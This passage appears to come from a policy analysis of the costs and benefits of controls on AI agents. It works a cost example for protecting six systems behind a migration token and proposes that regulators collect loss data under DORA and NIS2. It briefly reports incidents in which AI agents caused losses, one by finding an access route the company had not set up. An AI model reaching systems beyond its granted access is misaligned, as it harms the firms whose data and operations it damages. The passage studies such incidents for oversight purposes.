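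The most useful figure would be the share of losses that came through a route the company had not deliberately set up. PocketOS's agent found such a route, while the agents at Replit and DataTalks.Club used access their users had given them. Three cases are far too few to estimate that share.

Protecting the six systems behind the migration token would cost the accounts-payable company $5,000 a year each, or $30,000 in total. If an incident there would cost $200,000, protecting all six pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of an incident by at least 15 percentage points. At a real company, the threshold could be much lower if most of those systems already had good protection or a few cheap changes closed most of the routes.

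To work this out for companies in general, researchers would need four kinds of data from the same firms:

- the yearly cost of each control, including staff time and delayed work
- the value of the work the agent did
- each loss, divided into unrecoverable loss and downtime, with the route the agent took
- the number of agents and months of operation, including those without any incident

European regulators already collect part of this. Under DORA, supervisors can ask most financial firms to estimate their total yearly costs and losses from major incidents. Under NIS2, national contact points send the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, anonymised figures every three months. These include near misses that organisations reported voluntarily, so they could capture some of the blocked attempts missing from news coverage.

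NIS2 already requires the final report on an incident to give the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered it. Regulators could also ask whether an AI agent took the harmful action and how it got the access it used. The answers would show how many serious losses came through indirect routes, but regulators would still need figures from companies without incidents to calculate a rate.
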